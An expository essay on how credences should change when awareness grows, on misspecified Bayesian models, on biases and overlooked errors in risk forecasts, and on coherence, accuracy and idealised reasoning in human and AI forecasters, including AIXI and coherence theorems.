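Once someone thinks of a new possibility, they need a credence in it and may have to change their other credences. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. A person should keep the ratios between their credences in the old possibilities. If P is the credence before the discovery and P⁺ the credence after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

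P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the recipient of the book has credence 0.6 that it is a novel and 0.4 that it is poems. They then learn that short stories exist and give that possibility 0.1. The rule requires the other two to share the remaining 0.9 in the same ratio as before, so they get 0.54 and 0.36. If the recipient later learns that the book does not contain short stories, conditionalization reverses this change and restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

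The rule doesn't determine the 0.1. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule leaves the new credences partly undetermined, and they propose an extra assumption to narrow them down.

De Canson prefers to treat every growth in awareness as a finer division of possibilities the person already had. On her view, the recipient's original list includes "something else", and learning about short stories splits this into "short stories" and "something else still". The table compares the two approaches, assuming "something else" starts with a probability of 0.2.

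| | Novel | Poems | Short stories | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-all, before | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | – |
| No catch-all, after | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | – |
| With a catch-all, before | 0.48 | 0.32 | – | 0.20 |
| With a catch-all, after | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the person who is supposed to have a credence in it. They argue that to understand "everything else", the person would have to grasp the whole space of possibilities, including those they cannot describe. De Canson's best answer is that the probability axioms already require a credence in the negation of every claim the person considers. Anyone with a credence in "it is a novel or poems" must also have one in "it is neither", which is no harder to understand than "it will not rain".

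That answer works for a recipient who knows that other kinds of book might exist, but not for one who is convinced that every book must be a novel or a book of poems. De Canson says this person has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one, and so has the same problem as anyone else who falls short of logical omniscience.

### When the ratios should change

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) tests reverse Bayesianism with two cases. In one, you are staying with Bob, a tenant in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You have credence 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob, and therefore 0.5 that it is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires your credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay in the same ratio, so they must remain equal, which leaves no credence for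 the other tenant.

An obvious fix is to apply the rule only to the most specific possibilities, the landlord and Bob. If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each, and your credence that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6, which seems sensible.

In her other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you have credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in a lion. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge credence 0.2, the repaired rule gives heads and the lion 0.4 each, so your credence in tails rises to 0.6. But the coin is fair, and a new design on the tails side is no reason to think tails more likely. The two cases have the same logical structure and the same starting credences, so no rule that depends only on these can give the right credences in both.

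Steele and Stefánsson show that the ratios can also change when a person only draws a finer distinction. Suppose you think a cinema is equally likely to be showing a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that films differ in how difficult their language is. You know that the owner has simple tastes, so you have credence 0.8 that the film's language is easy. If you think 70% of films with easy language and 20% of the others are thrillers, your credence in a thriller should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1 to 1.5, although you have learned nothing new about the owner.

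A defender could split the change into two steps, in which you first notice the distinction and keep the old ratios, then learn from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens at the second step for you to learn from. They conclude that the ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides the process differently. He thinks you have to revise your view of what the possibilities are before any rule about credences can apply.

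Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, considers a case in which you have credence 1/3 in each of three possibilities, that your friend Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. He thinks you may reasonably give each of the four possibilities 1/4, which raises your credence that she is a liberal to 1/2. He adapted six arguments for conditionalization to such cases and found that they no longer agree, since some place no constraint on the new credences and others forbid any change in the old ones. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can plan how to respond to a particular new possibility before thinking of it.

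He explains the disagreement by saying that people rely on their old credences only while they still see the world through them. They tend to stop when they realise that they would have chosen different credences if they had known about the new possibility from the start. He presents this as a description, not a rule, but it is also useful advice. Someone who had always known about the other tenant would have had a higher credence that a tenant was singing, whereas someone who had always known about Stonehenge would still have given heads 0.5. The advice also fits how the widget tester should restore a hypothesis left out at the start. Pettigrew's permission to divide credence equally is less convincing, because the answer then depends on how many kinds of liberal someone happens to distinguish.

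### When every listed model is false

Until someone thinks of a new possibility, conditionalization divides all the credence among the models on the list, even if they are all false. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the credence then concentrates on the model or models closest to the truth. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) is the probability the model gives it, the divergence is

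D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. It measures how strongly an average observation favours the true probabilities over the model.

Suppose that one widget in four is bad, but the tester from the earlier example thinks that the rate is either one in three or one in six, with priors of 1/11 and 10/11. Each hypothesis is wrong by exactly 1/12, but the divergence is 0.016 for "one in three" and 0.022 for "one in six". If a quarter of the widgets tested are bad, the tester's credence in "one in three" rises to 0.97 after 1,000 widgets. After 5,000, the odds in favour of this false hypothesis are about 750 billion to one.

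When two false models are equally close to the truth, the credences may never settle. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in four or three times in four, and gives them equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one, in favour of the second hypothesis. The evidence has moved this person's credence in heads on the next toss from 0.5, which was correct, to almost 0.75.

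Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a different failure in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017). They simulated data in which one quantity depended on a few others, and compared models that used different numbers of variables. All the models assumed the same amount of random noise at every data point, but about half the points had none. The list of models included the true relationship, yet the posterior favoured models with many irrelevant variables and predicted much worse than the best model available. When the assumption about noise was true, the method worked well with the same amount of data.

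This happens because a mixture of models can be closer to the truth than any single model in it. In the coin example, an equal mixture of the two false hypotheses gives exactly the right probability of heads. In the simulations, a mixture of models that described the relationship badly could still give the data a high probability, so those models kept their credence.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly, by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1. They choose η by checking how well the resulting credences predict each observation from the earlier ones. With η = 0.1, the ten extra heads would make the odds 3 to 1 instead of 59,000 to 1. Slower learning improved the predictions in their simulations, but a person who uses any η below 1 is no longer conditionalizing.

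### Checks from outside the model

A person can also check whether the best model on the list fits the data at all. If one widget in three were bad, 5,000 widgets should include about 1,667 bad ones, with a standard deviation of 33. The tester has found 1,250, which is 12.5 standard deviations below that. The tester can therefore see that the model fits badly without having thought of "one in four" or given the catch-all a likelihood. The tester could also fit the models to part of the data and see how well they predict the rest.

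Such checks detect only the faults that people look for. If bad widgets tend to come in pairs, counting them will not reveal the pattern. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that checking models is essential to good Bayesian statistics but is not itself Bayesian updating. The tester's model gives "neither hypothesis is true" a probability of zero, and updating cannot raise it.

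A strict Bayesian who abandons a model after a failed check therefore breaks the rule of conditionalization, which can expose them to a Dutch book. Suppose their credence in A, conditional on a surprising result, is 0.6, but they will adopt 0.4 if the result occurs. A bookie can sell them a $1 bet on A for 59 cents, with a refund if there is no surprise. If the surprise occurs, the bookie buys the bet back for 41 cents, and the Bayesian loses 18 cents. By adding a small side bet on the surprise, the bookie can guarantee that the Bayesian loses whatever happens.

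To arrange these bets, however, the bookie has to know in advance which way the person's credence will move. The bookie can know this if the person always responds to a failed check in the same way. But if the failure leads the person to a model that nobody had thought of, neither of them could have known the new credences in advance.

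## What incoherence and omitted scenarios do to forecasts

People who suspect their list of possibilities is incomplete can reserve some probability for whatever is missing, but experiments on how people judge the causes of car trouble suggest that they reserve far too little.

### Missing branches on a fault tree

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to break down the ways a system can fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start. Its branches were causes such as a flat battery or a fuel system fault, with a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw it without three branches, including the starter and the ignition.

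People who saw the full tree put about 39% of failures on those three branches and 8% on "all other problems". On the shortened tree, "all other problems" included the missing causes and should have received about 47%, but people gave it 14%. Only about 6 of the 39 percentage points went to that category, and the rest went to the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

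Participants might have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included all the main causes. That would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about cars, but much less reasonable for a mechanic, who knows that ignition systems fail.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. Whoever draws up a list of scenarios can therefore influence a forecast by leaving causes out or by dividing some more finely than others.

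### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation for such results. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

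Suppose "a terrorist attack" has a support of 1 and "no attack" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of an attack is 0.10. Describing the same event as "an attack by Al Qaeda or by someone else" brings to mind more ways it could happen. If its support rises to 2, the judged probability rises to 2/11, or 0.18. Spelling out the ways an attack might fail to happen lowers the judged probability. "All other problems" is an extreme case because it brings nothing specific to mind, so the theory predicts that people will give it too little probability.

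Later experiments have often found this effect, which psychologists call unpacking. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites a 2005 study in which students forecast terrorism. The forecasts for attacks by Al Qaeda and by others added up to 2.4 times the forecast for terrorism as a whole.

The theory's other main prediction, that the judged probabilities add up to 1 when people compare only two hypotheses, has held up less well. Some studies have found such totals, but in several others, including one with intelligence analysts, they fell short of 1. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking an event into untypical examples can make it seem less probable. People who read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" may think of a narrower range of illnesses than people who read "disease". Descriptions therefore affect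 forecasts, but more detail does not always raise them.

Training in a standard method for comparing hypotheses does not seem to fix the problem. Mandel and colleagues gave fifty British intelligence analysts a fictional case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts knew each tribe's size and how common twelve characteristics were among its members. Some had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which sets out the hypotheses in a table and counts the evidence against each. The trained analysts' probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the untrained analysts', and both groups showed unpacking effects.

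### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Forecasters also tend to leave out the possibility that they have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the report's argument is sound, the report has calculated only P(X | A). The probability that matters is

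P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the report's own calculation hardly affects the answer.

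A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

"Probing the Improbable" sorts mistakes by whether the error lies in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have corrected his model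 by checking it more carefully, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay also supplies heat.

### The collider case

Their main example is the fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might destroy the Earth by producing "strange matter", which would convert ordinary matter on contact. A 1999 analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The reasoning was that if the collider could make strange matter, natural collisions between cosmic rays would already have made it and destroyed stars. The argument took about thirty steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

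In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed.

Ord and colleagues calculated how reliable the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would have to be. If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a probability that low without a further argument.

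Physicists have sometimes given much smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a safety analysis for CERN, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be right if the physics is right. But for an overall credence to be that low, the chance of a flaw in the argument times the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

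### Does this inflate every risk?

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty is, in general, as likely to lower a risk estimate as to raise it. If a report puts a risk at 10%, the same allowance for error changes it only to 9.99%, and if a report says that an event is almost certain, allowing for error lowers the probability. But when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for error is likely to raise it, because almost any other estimate is higher.

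How much higher depends on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest number to estimate. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability | Compared with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | twice as high |
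| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | the same |

Finding a flaw in an argument for safety returns us to what we would have believed without the argument, but the flaw is not itself evidence of danger. Many flaws are small mistakes that don't change the conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, repaired the flaw they had found and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the 1999 figure. Ord and colleagues have shown that a calculated risk of one in a billion cannot by itself settle the question of safety, but they have not shown that the true risk is near one in a million.

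They also consider the objection that their reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. Similarly, any scenario left out of a decision matters only if it favours one option over another. The risks cancel for pencils because nobody can suggest how dropping one would cause a disaster, whereas people have described ways that running a collider might.

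The argument also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and people should accept the report's figure. The probability is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times that figure.

The best way to guard against a flawed argument is to find a separate argument for the same conclusion. CERN's safety analysis gave three arguments that black holes made in its collider would not be dangerous. First, they should evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance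 of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. But if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared mistake undermined all three, the chance of all three failing would be at least 1 in 1,000.

### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasters who allow for mistakes give more honest individual forecasts. Making forecasts consistent with one another may also improve them, since incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent alternative, but it doesn't follow that more coherent people are more accurate.

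Most early studies found only a weak connection between coherence and accuracy. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues think that some of these studies were too small to detect one and measured coherence badly. For example, if someone's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another, the two errors cancel in an average, and the person looks perfectly coherent.

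Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, compared undergraduates and ordinary forecasters with "superforecasters", who had finished in the top 2% of large geopolitical forecasting tournaments. One problem in the study concerns a disease that affects 1% of women screened. The screening test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or about 8%, chance of having the disease.

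Superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on tests of coherence. This suggests that coherence and forecasting skill go together, but not that one produces the other, since superforecasters were also more intelligent and more motivated than the average forecaster, and they worked in teams. The tests measured whether they could reason with given probabilities, not whether their own forecasts about politics were consistent with one another.

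### Correcting and weighting forecasts

People who collect forecasts can use coherence without knowing why it is associated with accuracy. A standard method is the coherent approximation principle, which replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes the idea behind the principle as minimal mutilation.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 0.4 that Buzz Aldrin was, and 0.8 that one of them was. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 0.3. The smallest correction, measured by straight-line distance, splits the excess equally among the three and gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The table shows the total squared penalty for the three answers before and after the correction.

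| First person on the moon | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Aldrin | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Someone else | 1.29 | 1.26 |

The correction helps by the same small amount whatever the truth is. It can't tell anyone that the answer is Armstrong.

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) extended the method to groups whose members may skip questions. Collins and colleagues report that weighting by coherence improved the group's forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a similar method to nearly half a million estimates from roughly 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to more credible forecasters again significantly improved accuracy.

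Correcting incoherence can improve forecasts substantially. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) improved on a simple average by up to 30% when they corrected each person's answers and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less correction. In the experiment with the four tribes, Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error by 61% by making each analyst's probabilities add up to 1 and then averaging across analysts. The two figures are not comparable, because the 61% includes the benefit of averaging, while the 30% is a gain over a simple average.

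Collins and colleagues reanalysed Karvetski's data to find out why weighting people's forecasts by coherence works. Fifty-eight students had judged four related statements on each of sixty topics, including the moon landing. Even after making everyone's answers coherent, weighting by the coherence of the original answers cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire, although this made it harder for students to stay consistent. Students who knew that Armstrong was first on the moon still gave consistent answers, because true answers are always consistent with each other, while those who were guessing had forgotten their earlier guesses.

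On this explanation, coherence identified students who knew the answer to a particular question rather than students who reasoned well in general. Coherence on the other fifty-nine topics was a much less useful guide to whom to trust, which supports this explanation. The method worked for a different reason in a second data set, where 2,858 people had to calculate probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle. Anyone who used Bayes' theorem correctly would be both coherent and right. Weighting cut the error by up to 38%.

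### Why coherence does not give calibration

In the turtle experiments, four people answered 0.5 to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent, so the strongest forms of weighting gave them a lot of influence, which sometimes made large groups less accurate than smaller ones.

Coherence concerns only how forecasts relate to one another, whereas calibration requires that claims called 80% likely come true 80% of the time. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster always gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.1, which is coherent. Another always gives 0.35 and 0.75, which is incoherent because the two add up to more than 1. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors on both claims, the first forecaster averages 1.14 and the second 0.425. Correcting the second forecaster's numbers to 0.30 and 0.70 would lower the penalty only to 0.42.

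Coherent forecasters cannot discover that they are miscalibrated by examining their own credences. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. A forecaster who keeps giving rain a probability of 0.9 has to compare those forecasts with the weather records to find the error.

### Consistency checks on language models

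When a forecast concerns the distant future, there are no outcomes to check it against yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined whether coherence could stand in for accuracy until then. They asked eight language models logically related questions, each separately, and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other.

Their main measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. The trader may change each probability and then receives, in dollars,

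ln(new probability of what happens / old probability of what happens).

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader changes these to 0.4495 and 0.5505. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.65 cents on the first question and gains 11.66 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.62 cents on the first and loses 8.61 on the second. The profit is about one cent either way, and Paleka and colleagues counted any profit at least this large as a failure. The measure penalises the same error more heavily near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off by 0.1, but they allow a profit of 5.7 cents.

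The table gives results for four of their ten checks. The second column shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed each check on questions from forecasting websites. The last two columns show how closely failures correlated with inaccuracy, as measured by the squared penalty, across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| What the answers must satisfy | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, questions from news |
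|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A consequence is at least as probable as the claim | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well in both sets of questions, but the negation check predicted it poorly. This fits the results with people, since a model can pass the negation check by answering 0.5 every time. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may be better at both forecasting and giving consistent answers. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their forecasting errors, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined checks.

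They then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by enforcing consistency. Their program put related questions to the model, computed the trader's corrected probabilities and returned the corrected answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably on others, and they did not reliably become more accurate.

The accuracy-dominance theorem guarantees an improvement only for the whole set of answers, and the program reported just one. If the event in the example above happens, the correction lowers the total squared penalty for both questions from 0.610 to 0.606 but raises the penalty for the first question from 0.25 to 0.30. Even if the program had reported both answers, the total would have improved only slightly. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to pass them without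 forecasting any better.

### Language models as forecasters in 2026

Accuracy has improved quickly since those tests. In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) said that humans were still ahead of AI systems, but projected that the systems would overtake its user community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

On 5 September, an AI system won the website's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reported that the London company's system beat every human and all but one bot. Early in the tournament, it gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance, when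 the consensus was about 30%.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. It cites more formal evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own questions. It adds that the systems are sometimes overconfident and still make mistakes in applying probability.

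A good tournament score doesn't rule out such mistakes, because grading each answer separately doesn't penalise contradictions between answers. Contradictions matter more when people use the forecasts to make decisions, which often requires comparing what would happen under different policies. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog expected the systems to improve gradually at conditional questions, but thought they were still behind the best human forecasters.

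## Probabilistic reasoning about advanced AI

Nobody can yet test an AI system far more capable than today's, so people who want to predict how one would behave often turn to theory. They often infer that more capable systems will be closer to an ideal Bayesian agent, which has coherent credences and maximises expected utility. Whether this is right depends on which ideal agent they have in mind and why capability should bring a system closer to it.

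### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The best-known ideal predictor bases its predictions on every program that could be producing its observations. Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s, started from a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, a particular program of n bits has probability 1/2ⁿ. Solomonoff used these probabilities as priors, so a program of 10 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one of 20 bits. The predictor discards programs whose output conflicts with the observations, then averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

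*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares Solomonoff induction to dividing trust among experts. Suppose one expert is a program 100 bits long, and a predictor's loss on each observation is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that observation. The expert starts with a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰, so Solomonoff induction's total loss can never exceed the expert's by more than 100, however long the observations continue.

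This predictor uses a complete list of the computable hypotheses and everything each of them implies. No computer can run it, because no procedure can determine in general whether a program will ever produce more output.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds choices and rewards. A plan specifies an action for every series of observations that AIXI might receive, and

value of a plan = Σ (1/2ⁿ) × total reward if this program is the environment,

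where the sum runs over all programs that fit the history so far. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan. Suppose it has one choice left, between two levers, and only two programs fit. In a 10-bit program, the left lever pays 1 and the right pays nothing. In a 12-bit program, the left pays nothing and the right pays 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left lever is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the right 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

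*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the AIXI framework as today's best understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit. AIXI's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some choices make the prior "dogmatic". For example, such a prior might make AIXI so confident that pulling a particular lever would be disastrous that it would never try it.

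### The argument from coherence theorems

The usual explanation of why a real system should come to resemble AIXI relies on coherence theorems. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states the classic one, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved for preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), has no cycles in its preferences (transitivity), and never reverses a preference abruptly after a tiny change in the probabilities (continuity). Suppose also that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two it prefers (independence). Then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

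An agent with intransitive preferences can pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, as with the devil's tickets. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate agents with such exploitable preferences. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. But a trained agent often does not pursue that reward as its goal, especially in situations unlike those it was trained in.

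The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it implies nothing about whether the agent's beliefs are coherent. Savage's theory derives credences from preferences, but only by assuming a complete list of states. Competition also removes only the inconsistencies that someone finds and profits from. An agent with credence 0.1 in each possible value of a digit of pi loses nothing until it bets against a rival who has computed the digit.

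Completeness is the most doubtful of the four conditions. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Paris with a bonus to the same job without one, but cannot compare either with a job in Rome. It might swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, and end up worse off. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The agent can avoid it by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2023 result by Petersen that a suitable rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The paper adds that maximising expected utility can take more computation than the benefit justifies.

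Coherence alone also predicts little about a system's behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that any behaviour can trivially be described as maximising expected utility if utilities are assigned to whole histories. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history with its exact twitches and 0 to all others. To predict behaviour, we have to add assumptions about what the system values. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reported that researchers disagree about how far the coherence theorems apply to future AI systems.

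### What success at difficult tasks requires

There is a better argument that capability requires accurate beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume only that an agent succeeds at its tasks, and not that it satisfies axioms of rationality, which they say current systems violate. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe its choices can then work out the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

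√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. If one is achievable only when a machine jams often and the other only when it jams rarely, the agent's choice indicates how often the machine jams.

The table shows the largest possible error for an agent that succeeds half as often as the best one.

| Steps in the longest goals | Error when p is 0.5 | Error when p is 0.001 |
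|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.14 | 0.009 |
| 5,001 | 0.014 | 0.0009 |

The agent with the longer goals must be nearly right about common events. But it could still act as though a 1-in-1,000 event had a probability of about 1 in 9,400, and the agent with the shorter goals could ignore that event completely. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent need not learn about rare transitions.

The original result assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to less restrictive conditions. Levine cautions that an earlier theorem of this kind implies nothing about whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

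These results support the claim that more capable systems predict better in the areas where they succeed, but they give much less support to the claim that such systems have coherent credences about everything. This matters for safety because a very capable agent can still have poor estimates of the rare events that cause accidents.

### Does the ideal reasoner do the same thing?

Richard Ngo makes a more basic objection in *Against strong bayesianism*. He disputes the view that Bayesian theory defines an ideal of rationality that should shape how we think about less capable agents. He argues that an idealised version of a process may be a different kind of thing from the process itself.

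Ngo's example is Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine consisting of a gigantic lookup table. A table for just 100 yes-or-no observations would need about 10³⁰ rows. Suppose Blockhead's table lists the best action for every series of inputs it could receive in a million years. Blockhead would then behave like an ideal superintelligence without doing anything like thinking, and studying it would teach us little about how advanced AI works. Ngo thinks Solomonoff induction has the same fault, because it simulates every possible universe, whereas a thinker has to decide what to consider.

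Ngo also imagines Alice, who wants to be more like an ideal Bayesian, asking Bob whether she should stop updating on old evidence, consider every sceptical hypothesis and calculate her credences to many decimal places. Bob tells her each time to use common sense instead. He is left with advice such as starting from base rates, which Ngo thinks we can justify without any theorem about ideal reasoners.

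One commenter offered an analogy with the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. Its equations alone will not save fuel, but an engineer who understands them can find where a real engine wastes heat. Another commenter described working on a company's spelling checker, whose code turned out to combine a prior with evidence. The code raised two of the probabilities to different powers, chosen to fit the data, and he could think of no good reason for the difference. He investigated and found that his colleagues had been testing the program partly on its own training data. Fixing this and making the powers equal improved the results.

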